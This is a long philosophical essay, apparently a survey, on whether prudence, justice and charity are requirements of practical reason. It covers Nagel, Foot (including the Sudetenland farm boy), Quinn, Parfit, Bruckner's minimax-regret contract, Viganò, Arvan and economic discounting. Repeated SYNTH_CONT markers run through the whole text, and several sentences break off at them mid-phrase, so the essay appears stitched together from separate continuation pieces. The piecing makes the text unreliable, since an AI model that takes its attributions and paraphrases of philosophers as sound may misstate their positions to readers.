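In Step 3, Nagel extends the argument from times to persons. In the first half, he required the traveller to accept the same justification regardless of the current month, and he now requires people to accept the same justifications regardless of who they are.

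Korsgaard illustrates the argument with a familiar question, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" A man who is tormenting a stranger should imagine a stranger tormenting him. Nagel thought he would resent this, not merely dislike it. His resentment would involve the thought that his tormentor had a reason to stop, simply because he, the victim, disliked it. To a stranger he is just some person or other. So if his dislike gives the stranger a reason to stop, he must accept that other people's dislike gives him a reason to stop too.

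### Can the egoist refuse?

The egoist will probably reject step 3. Suppose an egoist in hospital has forgotten which bed he is in. He reads that the man in bed four will be in pain unless somebody presses a button. He judges that the man in bed four has reason to press it, but he does nothing until he learns that he is in bed four himself. A kind patient wouldn't have waited, but the egoist could fully believe that the man in bed four was real. He thinks he needs to know who is in pain before he knows whether he has a reason to press the button.

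The spender could make a similar reply to the first half of Nagel's argument, by saying that he needs to know when a pain will occur. If dissociation doesn't show that the egoist is mistaken, it isn't clear that it can show that the spender is. Any advantage the first half has must come from examples such as the Italian lessons, because most people find it more obvious that the traveller has a reason to take them than that an egoist is irrational.

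The argument from resentment is more promising, since few people can imagine being tormented without thinking that the tormentor ought to stop. But it may show only that each person has a reason not to torment others, so it supports justice more easily than charity. The woman next door didn't cause her neighbour's pain. If she were the one in pain, she might be disappointed that nobody came without thinking that everyone who heard her had a reason to come.

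Piper raises another problem in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. Nagel seems to hold that a person accepts a justification for acting if and only if he judges that he has an objective reason. Piper doubts that Nagel can then distinguish subjective reasons from desires that aren't reasons. Nagel needs this distinction because his solipsist is meant to have reasons of his own and to be wrong in thinking that other people's reasons don't count for him. Nicholas Sturgeon discussed Nagel's step to other people in *Altruism, Solipsism, and the Objectivity of Reasons* (1974). Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, argues that any argument of this kind must fail.

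### What Nagel took back

Nagel originally claimed that only objective reasons were acceptable. In a postscript that Korsgaard quotes, he said the argument really showed that every subjective reason has a corresponding objective one, and that the subjective reasons might still have "some independent force".

Suppose that by helping her neighbour, the woman next door would lose 2 units of welfare and the neighbour would gain 9. If all reasons are objective and only welfare matters, she has more reason to help. But if she also has a subjective reason to protect her own welfare, she might have more reason to stay in bed, even though her neighbour's pain would still give her a reason to get up.

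In his 1979 Tanner Lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel still compared objectivity about values to the rejection of solipsism. He now thought that a person who steps back from his own point of view may endorse some of his original reasons, reject others and find new ones. But he doubted that all values are objective, and he thought that getting as far as possible from one's personal perspective isn't always the way to find the truth in ethics.

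According to *Going Nowhere*, Nagel went further in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), where he tried to give the personal point of view its due while still defending the objectivity of ethics. He now believed that some subjective reasons have no objective counterpart. For example, a man who wants to climb Kilimanjaro may have a good reason to do so, though nobody else has a reason to help him. Nagel said something similar about people's special obligations to their own children, and about our reasons not to lie or kill even when doing so would have better results. Korsgaard thinks Nagel was influenced by Bernard Williams's complaint that people can't lead their own lives if they have to be impartial about everything.

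Nagel didn't change his mind about pain. He wrote that "suffering is a bad thing, period, and not just for the sufferer" (quoted by Korsgaard). He thought the woman next door had a reason to relieve her neighbour's pain, though not to help her neighbour up a mountain. He argued that we can think about a pain without thinking about whose it is, and that it seems no less dreadful when we do. An egoist can agree that the pain is dreadful but deny that this gives him a reason to relieve it, so Nagel still has to explain why it does.

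The Kilimanjaro example also raises a problem for prudence. A man of thirty might not care about mountains but know that he will want to climb Kilimanjaro at fifty. If reasons are timeless, he has reason to stay fit for the climb. But if another man's ambition gives him no reason to help, he may wonder why his own future ambition should give him a reason to stay fit. Nagel could answer that the future ambition will be the man's own, but this relies on a difference between persons and times that Nagel's original argument didn't allow for.

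### Adding up welfare

Nagel's original position has another awkward feature. In *The Possibility of Altruism*, he argues that the case for prudence extends to other people. Yet in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, Brink cites that book when he includes Nagel among the philosophers who let us balance gains and losses within a life but object when utilitarians do the same across lives. If a larger benefit next year can justify a loss to me today, we might expect a larger benefit to a stranger to justify a loss to me too.

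Nagel can avoid this result by separating the question of whether a pain gives me a reason at all from the question of how to combine several reasons. He can say that persons and times are alike in the first respect but not in the second.

Korsgaard gives a possible ground for this difference. She suggests that people may share reasons because each person's good is good for that person and others come to share his ends. Nobody gets the sum of my happiness and yours. Suppose we can prevent either 10 units of pain for one man or 6 units for each of two others. A utilitarian adds the sixes and helps the two. On Korsgaard's view, all three men's pains can give us reasons, but the sum of the two smaller pains isn't an additional evil, because nobody suffers 12 units. If one man had the two pains of 6 on different days, he would suffer all 12.

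This removes the inconsistency but somewhat weakens Nagel's argument. If reasons become shared through people's attitudes and relationships, they might be shared only among friends or members of a community, as Korsgaard recognises when she asks why a value has to be shared by everyone. The woman next door might then have no reason to help a neighbour she barely knows. Nagel wanted to show that she has a reason simply because her neighbour is a person.

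### If only the first half succeeds

Suppose Nagel's argument works for a person's own future but not for other people. Then the spender is ignoring a reason, but the argument doesn't show that the woman next door is ignoring one too. This fits the usual opinion that he is irrational and she isn't. She might still have a reason to help, since the argument's failure doesn't show that she has none.

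It also wouldn't follow that everyone has most reason to do what is best for himself, because our future reasons aren't all about our own welfare. A man who is about to become a father will soon have reasons to look after his child. If future reasons count now, he already has reason to prepare, even if he doesn't yet care about the child and will gain nothing himself. A woman who will have to keep a promise next year has reason now to make sure that she can.

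In the first half of Nagel's argument, the Italian lessons show at most that future reasons have some force now. Someone who discounts his future welfare at 3% a year can accept this, since he still gives distant benefits some weight. To show that he should give them full weight, Nagel needs the stronger claim that a person must be able to judge the strength of his reasons without considering the date. The discounter will reject that claim, much as the egoist rejects the claim that he must judge his reasons without considering who he is.

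## The view that justice and charity belong to practical reason as much as prudence does

Nagel argued for prudence first and then tried to extend his argument to other people. Foot came to think that prudence has no such priority, because our reasons to look after ourselves need as much defence as our reasons to be just and charitable. She reached this view late, and for part of her career she defended the ordinary opinion that the spender is irrational, while the woman who ignores her neighbour is bad but not irrational.

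### Foot's first two views

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), Foot first held, in *Moral Beliefs* (1959), that everyone has reason to do what is in his interests, and that being virtuous is always in his interests. She compared injustice to an injured limb. An injury can occasionally be useful, but nobody has reason to want one for its own sake, because people need working limbs for almost anything they do. People also need each other's trust and help, which an unjust person puts at risk.

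The difficulty for this view is what Foot called the "tight corner", where acting justly requires a great sacrifice from someone and brings him nothing. She first replied that we should ask whether it is rational to have a just disposition, not whether each just act is rational. But a man in a tight corner has to decide about a single act, and his just disposition may be about to ruin him. Foot later gave this difficulty as a reason for changing her mind.

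In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Foot compared morality with etiquette. Etiquette requires people to answer a third-person invitation in the third person, even if they think the rule is nonsense. So "should" can apply to people regardless of what they want, yet we don't think that etiquette by itself gives anyone a reason to act. Foot found no proof that the moral "should" was different, and she concluded that a man who rejects morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency."

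Foot didn't think this put morality in danger. A man may simply care about other people's suffering, and so want what a charitable person wants. He may act justly because he loves truth and liberty. She remarked that during the siege of Leningrad, only the citizens' devotion to the city kept the Germans out, and that it didn't trouble them that their fellow citizens might not have had this devotion.

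In the same paper, Foot said that a man acts irrationally when he defeats his own purposes, either by frustrating his ends or by doing what is "calculated to be disadvantageous". The spender's spree frustrates none of his ends, but it is disadvantageous. The woman next door does neither when she stays in bed. So Foot seems to have held the ordinary view that the spender is irrational and the woman is not, and the encyclopedia reads her this way, but she gave no argument for counting disadvantage and leaving out harm to others. She later told Voorhoeve that at the time she had made all reasons depend on desires, which would mean that the spender was not irrational either.

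### McDowell's comparison

John McDowell replied to her in *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978), partly by discussing prudence. Suppose a man sees a doctor because he thinks a lump on his neck may be dangerous. He no doubt wants to be healthy in future, but McDowell thought we say so only because we already understand that he took the danger as a reason. In McDowell's view, the man's belief could move him without a separate desire.

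McDowell then asked why the reasons that move people to act virtuously shouldn't be like this. In his view, as *Categorical Moral Requirements* (Bakhurst 2022) explains, a woman may see that her words have embarrassed someone and take this as a reason to apologise. She will then want to apologise, but her desire follows from the way she sees the situation.

This comparison shows that someone who accepts prudential reasons without a prior desire can't reject moral reasons merely for lack of such a desire. That was awkward for Foot if she still thought the spender irrational. A strict Humean can reject both kinds of reason when the desire is absent, because the comparison doesn't show that embarrassment or pain really is a reason for everybody.

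Bakhurst also mentions D. Z. Phillips's reply to the comparison with etiquette, which is that a member who finds a club's rules tiresome can resign, but nobody can resign from morality. This is true, but Foot had already allowed that bad behaviour is still bad when the agent is indifferent. A villain who doesn't care about morality is still a villain, but he can ask why that should bother him.

Foot eventually adopted a position close to McDowell's. Oxford University Press's summary of her essay *The Rationality of Moral Action* gives her example of a person who stops smoking. Foot thinks this person has recognised a reason we all have to be concerned for our future, whereas a critic might trace the decision to a desire for a healthy old age.

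### The farm boy from the Sudetenland

In *Rationality and Goodness*, Foot tests theories of rationality against a real and difficult choice. On 3 February 1944, a young man identified only as a farm boy from the Sudetenland wrote to tell his parents that he was going to die. He and his friend Gustave G. had refused to sign up for the SS. He wrote that he knew what the SS had to do, and that they would both "rather die than stain our consciences with such deeds of horror". Foot asks whether his choice was rational, and on what theory.

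A desire theorist might say that the boy's choice was rational because he says he would rather die. Foot thinks there are only two ways to take this. If we infer his strongest desire from his choice, every choice is automatically rational. Otherwise, we have to suppose that he had stopped wanting to live or fearing hanging, which is quite unrealistic. McDowell had suggested that moral requirements "silence" competing considerations, but Foot says that if they do, it isn't by making such desires disappear.

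Foot moves too quickly here. The boy might have wanted very much to live but wanted even more to have no part in the horrors, and what he had said and done before could be evidence of this, apart from his final choice. A Humean could then call his refusal rational without distorting anything. But its rationality would depend on how strongly he happened to feel. On this view, another recruit who knew just as much about the SS but minded a little less would have most reason to join. Foot wants to say that the deeds themselves gave both of them a reason to refuse, which a desire theorist can't say.

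The self-interest theory does worse, because joining would have saved the boy's life and probably brought him rewards. A defender of the theory can point to the remorse he would have felt and the innocent pleasures he could no longer have enjoyed. Foot accepts that these are real losses, but she suspects special pleading. Whether a particular man would suffer enough remorse to make his life worse than an early death is a question of fact, and philosophers who want morality to benefit those who practise it tend to assume that he would.

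One could instead change the idea of what is good for a person. Foot asked Voorhoeve to consider Frederick and Rosemary West, a couple who abused and murdered children. If somebody had enabled them to go on enjoying this, she thought, we wouldn't say that he had benefited them. So "happiness" can mean the enjoyment of good things, and a life in the SS wouldn't provide much of that. But a self-interest theorist who adopts this sense makes morality part of self-interest, so he can no longer offer self-interest as a neutral standard that justice must satisfy.

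### Quinn's question

Foot had spent most of her life looking for a theory of rationality that would fit such cases. Her friend Warren Quinn persuaded her to work in the other direction. In *Las concepciones neo-humeanas de la racionalidad práctica*, a critical study, Cázares Blanco (2016) reconstructs his argument against the neo-Humean theory, on which practical reason only finds means to whatever the agent wants. In outline, it goes like this:

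1. On the neo-Humean theory, a person can have perfect practical rationality while pursuing vile ends or using vile means.
2. Practical rationality is supposed to have authority over every other consideration when someone decides what to do.
3. It is also a quality of character, as courage and honesty are.
4. A quality that guides a person's actions, and is indifferent to whether they are shameful, is itself shameful. If I help an envious man plan how to ruin a colleague's reputation, I share in his vileness even if I don't share his envy.
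5. So, on the neo-Humean theory, the quality with the most authority over our conduct is a shameful one. This is absurd, and we should reject the theory.

Foot asks why anyone should care about having practical rationality, which we think of as a kind of master virtue, if it could require someone to join the SS. If a theory implies that the farm boy's refusal was irrational, she thinks we should reject the theory rather than change our opinion of the boy. Quinn used this argument against desire theories and self-interest theories, but Foot saw that it would count equally against any other theory with the same implication.

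Cázares Blanco rejects step 4. She imagines a greedy businessman who steals the formula for a medicine from a laboratory and then uses an excellent computer program to work out how to market it. The program isn't vile, because it can't assess or change his purposes. Neo-Humeans think that practical reason is like this program, in that it identifies means to purposes that come from the man's desires. She also rejects step 2, since Hume thought that reason by itself doesn't choose or recommend anything.

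This is a good defence of the Humean, but if practical reason has no more authority than the marketing program, the farm boy could be told that his refusal was "irrational" and have no cause to reconsider it. Foot could accept this, because her objection is to theories whose verdicts are supposed to tell us what to do.

The self-interest theorist can't use the same defence, because he thinks the spender ought to save despite not caring about being seventy. He needs his standard to have authority, so he has to say why anyone should obey a standard that sometimes favours joining the SS. He might reply that decency is sometimes irrational, however much we admire it. Quinn's argument doesn't refute this reply, but it gives us reason to doubt it unless we are more confident of the self-interest theory than we are that the farm boy had good reason to refuse, and most of us probably aren't.

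### No head start for prudence

In an interview for *The Philosophers' Magazine*, reprinted by Philosophy Experiments, Julian Baggini contrasts Foot's view with the orthodox assumption that only self-interest is unproblematic as a reason for action. Foot thinks all practical reasoning has to begin by taking something as a reason. On her view, the fact that smoking will kill me has no logical priority over the fact that a child is hungry.

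Foot's view doesn't depend on parity between persons and times. The parity argument rests on a comparison: if it doesn't matter when a pain comes, why should it matter who feels it? Its critics look for a difference between persons and times, as Brink does with compensation. Such a difference wouldn't undermine Foot's view, because she never claims that a neighbour's pain is like one's own pain next year. She thinks a promise, a hungry child and a risk of cancer are each a reason, even though they are unlike one another.

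Foot's example of prudence is a teenager who says he doesn't care about the risks of smoking. She thinks he is wrong to reject our "ought", because he has a reason not to smoke whatever he feels now. Anyone who agrees has to admit that some reasons don't depend on present desires. This removes an objection to moral reasons, but Foot isn't deriving them from prudential ones. She thinks that in both prudence and morality, we trust our judgement more than our theory of reasons. In a passage from *Natural Goodness* (2001) quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she says that when someone risks her future for a trivial desire, we go on calling this foolish and "shape our theory of reasons accordingly."

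Someone might trust the judgement about the smoker but not the one about the hungry child. Foot challenged Voorhoeve to find a basis for practical rationality that includes prudence but leaves out justice and charity. Compensation is perhaps the best candidate, since the smoker who gives up will get something in return. But it leaves out justice and charity only if nothing except a return to the agent can justify a sacrifice on his part, and Foot sees no reason to grant that.

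She doesn't claim that moral reasons always outweigh others. Family, friendship, interests and desires also give people reasons to act. A captured soldier may lie to save himself, and someone may break a trivial promise for an unexpected chance to do something they have wanted to do for years. It might be rational for the woman next door to stay in bed if she were a surgeon with an operation in the morning and her neighbour's pain were slight, but in the story she has no such excuse.

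### Whether this only redefines "rational"

Voorhoeve raised the case of the "cool calculating man", who cares nothing for morality and never will, and asked what good it does to call him irrational. Foot conceded that "irrational" might not be quite the right word, but she still thought the man defective because he fails to recognise and act on something that is a reason.

Foot's concession does little to weaken her view. If only incoherent people are irrational, the spender isn't irrational either. A self-interest theorist who still wants to call him irrational must mean that he ignores a reason. To avoid saying the same of the woman next door, the theorist must deny that her neighbour's pain is a reason for her, and he and Foot then disagree about what reasons people have, not just about how to use the word "irrational".

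Foot's change of mind was also substantive. In 1972 she allowed that an amoral man might deny having any reason to concern himself with suffering and injustice, but she later thought he would be mistaken.

Voorhoeve had a better objection. If a man pursues his own ends badly, we can appeal to what he already accepts, but if he has the wrong ends, we have nothing to appeal to. Voorhoeve asked why we should treat these as failures of one ability. Foot answered that human beings need both to take efficient means and to recognise relevant reasons, so a failure in either is a defect in practical rationality. This isn't enough, because human beings also need both sight and hearing, and we don't think of deafness as a kind of blindness. Foot could add that both failings are failures to act as one has reason to act, which is true if the man with the wrong ends has the reasons she thinks he has.

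### The clever villain

Foot could still say that a villain needn't be inconsistent. She gave up only the inference that he therefore needn't be acting against reason. She told Voorhoeve that practical rationality is the same as wisdom, which involves knowing what one's ends are worth as well as how to achieve them. A clever villain knows how to achieve his ends but not what they are worth. The same is true of a person who organises his whole life around being fashionable and says on his deathbed that he has wasted it on things that didn't matter, though his attitudes may have been perfectly coherent until then.

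Foot doesn't offer an argument that would move the villain. When Voorhoeve complained that telling people what is really important sounded like preaching, she cheerfully agreed, adding that there is good preaching and bad. If the villain asks why he should do what it is rational to do, she thinks he is asking for a reason "where reasons must a priori come to an end". The news of the concentration camps had led her to moral philosophy. She wanted to be able to say that the Nazis were wrong, not merely that she and they had different attitudes, and she didn't need to be able to convert them to say so.

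The spender won't be moved either, so if we infer from the villain's indifference that he has no reason, we must infer the same about the spender. McDowell was more cautious than Foot. He thought that someone who doesn't see moral reasons lacks a way of seeing situations, but need not be irrational. This view is easier to defend because it holds that the villain has moral reasons without accusing him of irrationality.

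### Whether human nature supports the virtues

Foot still had to explain what makes something the right thing to take as a reason. She began with plants and animals, which we judge by what members of their species need for the life they lead. An owl needs good night vision. A hedgehog that runs from a predator is defective, even if it gets away. A peacock needs its bright tail to find a mate. A blue tit apparently gets nothing from its small patch of blue, so one without the patch would be odd but not defective.

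Human beings act for reasons, so they can be defective in the reasons they respond to. Foot thinks facts about human life show which reasons they should respond to. Children are born helpless, and somebody has to look after them. People need to be able to bind one another by promises, and no society can do without a strict rule against killing someone and taking his tools. Old people, she says, don't just die suddenly but become ill and infirm and need help. On her view, this last fact gives the spender a reason of prudence to save and gives other people a reason of charity to help him if he hasn't, and neither reason is derived from the other.

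A critic may doubt that human needs support the traditional virtues as well as Foot thinks. Groups have often done well by treating outsiders cruelly, and a few cheats can prosper among honest neighbours. If "need" means what a species requires to survive and reproduce, ruthlessness might sometimes be a virtue. Foot's defenders reply that this misreads her. In *Natural Goodness* she says that being unable to have children is a defect but choosing not to have them needn't be, "because human good is not the same as plant or animal good." Her standard is a good human life, and she doesn't claim that biologists could discover what that is.

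Other critics say that her picture of species is out of date, because modern biologists explain organisms by genes and natural selection and don't assume that each species has a fixed way of life. Her defenders answer that we can't recognise that an animal is eating, as opposed to taking in material that happens to keep it alive, unless we have some idea of how its kind lives. They may be right, but that doesn't show which human dispositions are good.

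The defenders' first reply also limits what Foot can prove. If we already need a view of the good life to say what human beings need, a villain with a different view will list different needs. He might grant that people in general need justice but say that he does very well without it. Foot would reply that he is still defective, like the hedgehog that got away. But on her account a missing tooth is also a defect, and it gives its owner little reason to do anything. If the villain admits that he is defective and doesn't care, Foot has to say that his indifference is part of the defect. She then relies on the judgement that other people's needs are reasons, which she shares with Quinn and the farm boy but can't derive from facts about hedgehogs.

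Human needs also don't settle how much weight a reason deserves. Foot asked Voorhoeve whether it is irrational to discount the future, but she raised the question as a difficulty for desire theories and didn't answer it herself. On her view, the spender is defective because he gives his old age no weight. She offers no way to tell whether a man who discounts it at 3% a year is defective too. She was more certain that carelessness about oneself belongs with carelessness about others, so she disliked the word "moral", which people tend to reserve for how we treat others. Not looking after oneself seemed to her equally "a defect of the will."

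## The view that neglecting one's future is a moral fault

Like Foot, Parfit classed neglect of oneself with neglect of others, but for a different reason. He had come to believe that some very imprudent people aren't irrational, and he still wanted to be able to criticise them.

Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, described a young man who spends money that would have done him more good in old age. The young man cares less about his old age because he expects to have little in common with himself by then, not because it is far off. Parfit thought this might not be irrational but was "surely open to criticism". He suggested that morality might have to take over the cases that prudence no longer covered. Traditional morality included a few duties to oneself, such as developing one's talents, but no general duty not to ruin one's own future. Parfit thought it lacked such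 a duty partly because people already considered this behaviour irrational and saw no need to call it immoral too.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that calling the young man imprudent may not be enough, because "imprudent" could lose its force as a criticism, as "unchaste" has for people who see nothing wrong with unchastity. People who act imprudently get called idiots and mugs, which suggests that the complaint is about their rationality. Parfit had qualified his moral claim with "perhaps" in his talk, but in the book he said outright that great imprudence is morally wrong. Bernard Williams, reviewing the book, remarked that feckless readers who had hoped it would liberate them would be disappointed.

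### What would make it wrong

Parfit offered two possible grounds for this view. One is an impartial principle of beneficence. A man who takes a small benefit now that will cause him greater suffering later increases the sum of suffering, and it is no excuse that he is the one who will suffer. The other is that people have special obligations to those they are related to in certain ways, such as their parents, pupils and clients, and a person's relation to his future self may create a similar obligation. Parfit gave the example of a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that he may suffer for it in fifty years. The boy thinks of his future self somewhat as he thinks of his friends' aged parents, and it would be wrong to put those parents at risk of a painful death.

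The impartial principle counts against more acts than Parfit needs it to. If a man gives up 8 units of his own welfare so that a stranger can have 5, the principle counts against his act because it makes the outcome worse, but most people would call him generous, though a little foolish.

Special obligations avoid this result, but they fit badly with the rest of Parfit's argument. He thinks the young man may care less about his old age because his connection with it is weak. If the obligation comes from the same connection, it should also be weak in the cases where Parfit wanted morality to take over. The impartial principle doesn't have this problem, since it would apply even if the old man were a stranger.

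Other philosophers discussed the proposal in *Summary of discussion* (Dennett 1982), printed in the same volume of *Synthese*. According to an abstract of the discussion, Daniel Dennett suggested that imprudence is immoral insofar as it later burdens society. Parfit argued that adding to the sum of suffering is open to moral criticism even without such effects. Harry Frankfurt and Alasdair MacIntyre proposed other models, drawing on values concerning a person's relation to himself and on special duties like those of parents. Richard Rorty questioned whether one must choose between irrationality and immorality.

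Dennett's suggestion probably covers most real cases, because other people usually have to pay when someone fails to provide for his old age. But it leaves out the suffering of the imprudent person. It implies that a rich man who wrecks his health and pays for his own nurses does nothing wrong, and neither does the spender if he is right that nobody will rescue him.

Rorty's doubt is reasonable as a point about words, since we call people lazy or shallow without first deciding whether they are irrational or immoral. But it leaves open whether the spender has a reason to save.

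### A contract between the times of a life

If people owe something to their later selves, we need to know how much. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, gives the example of a man who achieves everything he wanted in his youth but in old age thinks it was all worthless. Bricker thinks neither the man's youthful opinion nor his later one can settle how prudent his life was, so a theory of prudence has to provide a way to decide between them. He leaves aside whether it is rational to be prudent.

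A person's present and future desires may only appear to conflict. For example, a diner ordering a huge meal may want dessert, though he will be too full to want it when it comes. If he wants dessert only if he will still want it then, there is no conflict to settle.

For the conflicts that remain, Donald Bruckner proposed a contract. Rawls had asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in it. Bruckner applies this idea to a single life. Viganò explains in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves* (2023) that each party to Bruckner's contract represents the person at one time. The parties know general facts about human nature, but not which time they represent or what they will want then. Each tries to secure his own interests and wants to avoid regretting losses he could impose on the others. Bruckner concludes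 that they would choose the minimax regret principle, which is to make the greatest regret as small as possible.

Suppose a man has $120,000 to divide between himself at forty and himself at seventy-five. His pension will cover necessities, and we can ignore interest. At forty, each $10,000 adds 3 units to his welfare. At seventy-five it adds only 1, because he will be too ill to enjoy much. Each self's regret is the most welfare he could have got from the savings minus the welfare he gets from them.

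| Rule | Spent at 40 | Spent at 75 | Welfare at 40 | Welfare at 75 | Total | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | $120,000 | $0 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 12 |
| Protect the worse-off time | $30,000 | $90,000 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Minimax regret | $90,000 | $30,000 | 27 | 3 | 30 | 9 |

A planner who maximises total welfare gives later welfare its full weight but still leaves nothing for age seventy-five, because the money would do the old man less good. Protecting whichever self is worse off makes the two equally well off but halves the total. Minimax regret gives the old man something without making the younger one give up most of what he could enjoy. Viganò also describes Adam Cureton's proposal that people who have suddenly lost the values they lived by should maximise average welfare while guaranteeing every self a basic minimum. If the minimum here were 2 units,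 the old man would get $20,000 and the total would be 32.

The table assumes that each self cares only about himself. Bruckner showed that the more a person's selves care about one another, the closer minimax regret comes to maximising the total. In this example, if the old man cares more than a third as much about the younger man's welfare as about his own, he too would rather the younger man had all the money. So this contract benefits the older self most when the selves are fairly indifferent to one another.

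All three rules would forbid the spender's spree, because he loses more from it than he gains, and the loss comes when he is already badly off. Nobody behind the veil has reason to give later welfare less weight merely because it is later, since he doesn't know whether his own place in time is early or late.

But the spender knows that he is thirty, and he may ask why he should care what he would have chosen if he hadn't known his age. When a rich man asks this kind of question about Rawls's contract, Rawls's followers can reply that justice requires him to set his own position aside. They can give the spender the same answer only if he already owes his later self fair treatment. A contract may therefore help to work out how much he owes his later self, but it doesn't show that he owes it anything.

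### Releasing oneself from the duty

Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that there can't be duties to oneself. If I owe you money, you can release me from the debt. Likewise, if I owed something to myself, I could release myself whenever I liked, so the duty wouldn't bind me.

Viganò adopts a reply from Paul Schofield. A man of thirty owes the duty to himself at seventy, and only his seventy-year-old self could release him from it. By then, it will be too late to perform the duty.

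Schofield's reply works against a man who just declares himself released from the duty. It works less well if he has good reason to think he won't mind later. People often borrow a friend's bicycle without asking because they are sure he would agree, and a man of thirty might be equally sure that at seventy he will think the parties were worth it. The reply also treats his present and future selves as separate. Someone who thinks there is just one person, who both owes the duty and benefits from it, may see no reason why that person can't waive it now.

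Singer's objection doesn't affect the impartial principle of beneficence. On that principle, it is wrong to increase suffering whether or not anyone in particular has a right to complain, so there doesn't have to be anyone who could release the spender from this duty.

### Claims of a self who doesn't exist yet

Parfit compared future selves to future generations. We can harm both, but they can't defend themselves, and they "have no vote". Some philosophers think only existing beings can have rights, so they deny that future generations have any. They could say the same about future selves.

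Viganò answers with the example of someone who injects another person with a virus that causes no symptoms for fifteen years and then kills him. She thinks this violates the right to life of the victim's future self, even though that self doesn't exist at the time of the injection. But the victim already exists then, so we can explain what is wrong with the injection by saying that it wrongs him, without appealing to a future self. A better example might be someone who buries poison where a child not yet born will dig. The child will have been wronged, and it seems no defence that the child didn't exist when the poison was buried.

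A harder problem arises when an act determines which self will exist. Viganò discusses Bert, a motorcyclist who refuses to wear a helmet and has an accident that leaves him, in effect, a different person. The new person's life is worth living, and he would never have existed without the accident, so it is hard to say that refusing the helmet made him worse off.

Viganò replies that the problem concerns literal identity, whereas she treats a person's selves as distinct only when he is deciding what to do. She takes no position on whether they are distinct in any deeper sense. This may be enough for Bert's case, but it weakens the reply to Singer. She needs the selves to be separate enough that one can't waive another's claims, but not so separate that an act can't harm the self it brings into existence. This difficulty doesn't arise for the spender if he will be much the same man at seventy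 whether or not he saves.

People also shape what their later selves will want. Bricker thinks it is prudent to make oneself want what one will get. This seems less admirable if later selves have claims on us, because a man could then meet his obligations by making sure he will expect very little. If parents discouraged their child's ambitions because they wanted to save on school fees, they wouldn't have treated the child well, even if he grew up content.

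Viganò's own theory is designed to prevent this. Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, so parents mustn't close off important options before the child is old enough to choose. He didn't extend this right to an adult's future self, because he thought the adult's present autonomy came first, but Viganò does. She holds that a person should preserve the things, such as health, education and an adequate income, that his later self will need to pursue any set of values. So a young athlete should get enough schooling for another career, which is close to Brink's advice.

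On this view, the spender wrongs himself at seventy by leaving himself poor and ill. Someone who discounts his future welfare at 3% a year needn't wrong his later self, provided he protects that self's necessities for agency. Viganò says a choice either protects the later self's agency or doesn't. This is a drawback if many small losses to the later self never quite deprive him of a necessity, because the view then wouldn't count them as a wrong.

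### Interference for people's own good

Parfit thought that if great imprudence is seriously wrong, other people have more right to prevent it. A man who is merely irrational can say that this is his own affair, but we don't generally think people have a right to do serious wrong. Parfit had left the question open in his talk, but in the book he concluded that we ought to prevent great imprudence, even by coercion. He accepted that the usual objections to paternalism still apply, since people should learn from their own mistakes and outsiders are less likely to know what is a mistake.

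He moves rather quickly from calling an act wrong to justifying coercion. It may be seriously wrong to abandon an old friend who needs you, but few people think the police should make you visit him. We are more willing to use force when someone is about to injure another person without their consent. Whether the spender is doing that depends on whether he and the old man he will become count as separate parties, the question that divides Singer and Schofield. A law that makes people pay into a pension is easier to defend than one that forbids them to smoke, since it takes away less of their freedom and requires lawmakers to know less about their lives.

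### Deriving morality from prudence instead

Parfit and Viganò both extend morality to cover prudence. Arvan (2020), in *Neurofunctional Prudence and Morality*, goes in the opposite direction and tries to derive morality from prudence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a lot is at stake, people sometimes want to know what they will care about later, so that they can avoid doing something they will regret.
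2. They can't know this, because their lives may go in many directions. Arvan calls this the problem of possible future selves.
3. People can choose some of their interests, however. A person's present self and all his possible future selves could therefore agree on interests to share, whatever happens.
4. Some of these possible selves are selfish, some care about a few other people, and some care about every creature that can feel.
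5. An agreement that they could all accept must be fair to the selfish ones and also to everyone the others might care about. Acting on it therefore means treating other people and animals fairly.

Arvan derives principles from this agreement that require people to avoid coercing others and to help those who need and want help. He starts from the idea that people should take the means to their ends, which he says even criminals and psychopaths seem to recognise.

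Suppose the woman next door would lose 2 units of welfare by getting up to help her neighbour. She thinks there is a 1% chance that she will become a much kinder person and suffer 50 units of regret for having stayed in bed. Her expected regret is half a unit, so on an ordinary calculation she should stay in bed. Arvan rules out this calculation by not letting the parties to the agreement bet on probabilities. He argues that a whole life is so uncertain that prudent people learn to treat immoral acts as risks never worth taking. This may be good advice for someone tempted to commit fraud, but it is much less convincing for a woman who knows that nobody will find out and that she has never been troubled by such things.

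It is also unclear why only kind and selfish selves should have a say. She might come to hate her neighbour and regret helping. If every possible self has to agree, the spiteful ones could refuse.

Some critics say there is nothing moral about Arvan's agreement, because it only protects a person from regret. Arvan answers that the agreement requires her to consider everyone's interests impartially, and his principle requires her to pursue the agreed aims for their own sake. But her reason for adopting the principle is still that she might otherwise be sorry, whereas a charitable person wouldn't need to consider her possible future selves before helping others.

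Parfit and Viganò assume that it is wrong to harm other people, so they give no reason to a man who asks why he should care about that. Arvan can give him one, but only if he cares about what he will want later, which the spender doesn't. If the spender is kind to other people, Parfit may be able to persuade him that the old man he will become deserves the same consideration, but Arvan can't persuade him of anything until he worries about regretting his choices.

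## Whether consistency over time rules out discounting

The spender is hard to argue with because he can reject any claim about what he ought to care about, but he couldn't so easily dismiss a proof that his own preferences conflict. Many economists think most ways of discounting the future can be proved to produce such a conflict. If this were true of every way of discounting, a Humean would have to accept prudence as a requirement of reason, since even Humeans criticise conflicting preferences.

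### From a defect to a formula

Early economists had no proof of this kind and didn't think they needed one. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, describes a rule that W. S. Jevons proposed in 1871 for spreading goods over time. In each period, one multiplies the benefit of an extra unit by the probability of getting it and by the weight one gives to pleasure at that distance. The best plan makes this product equal in every period. Jevons thought it rational to allow for probability but not to give later pleasures less weight, writing that for a person of perfect good sense "time should have no influence".

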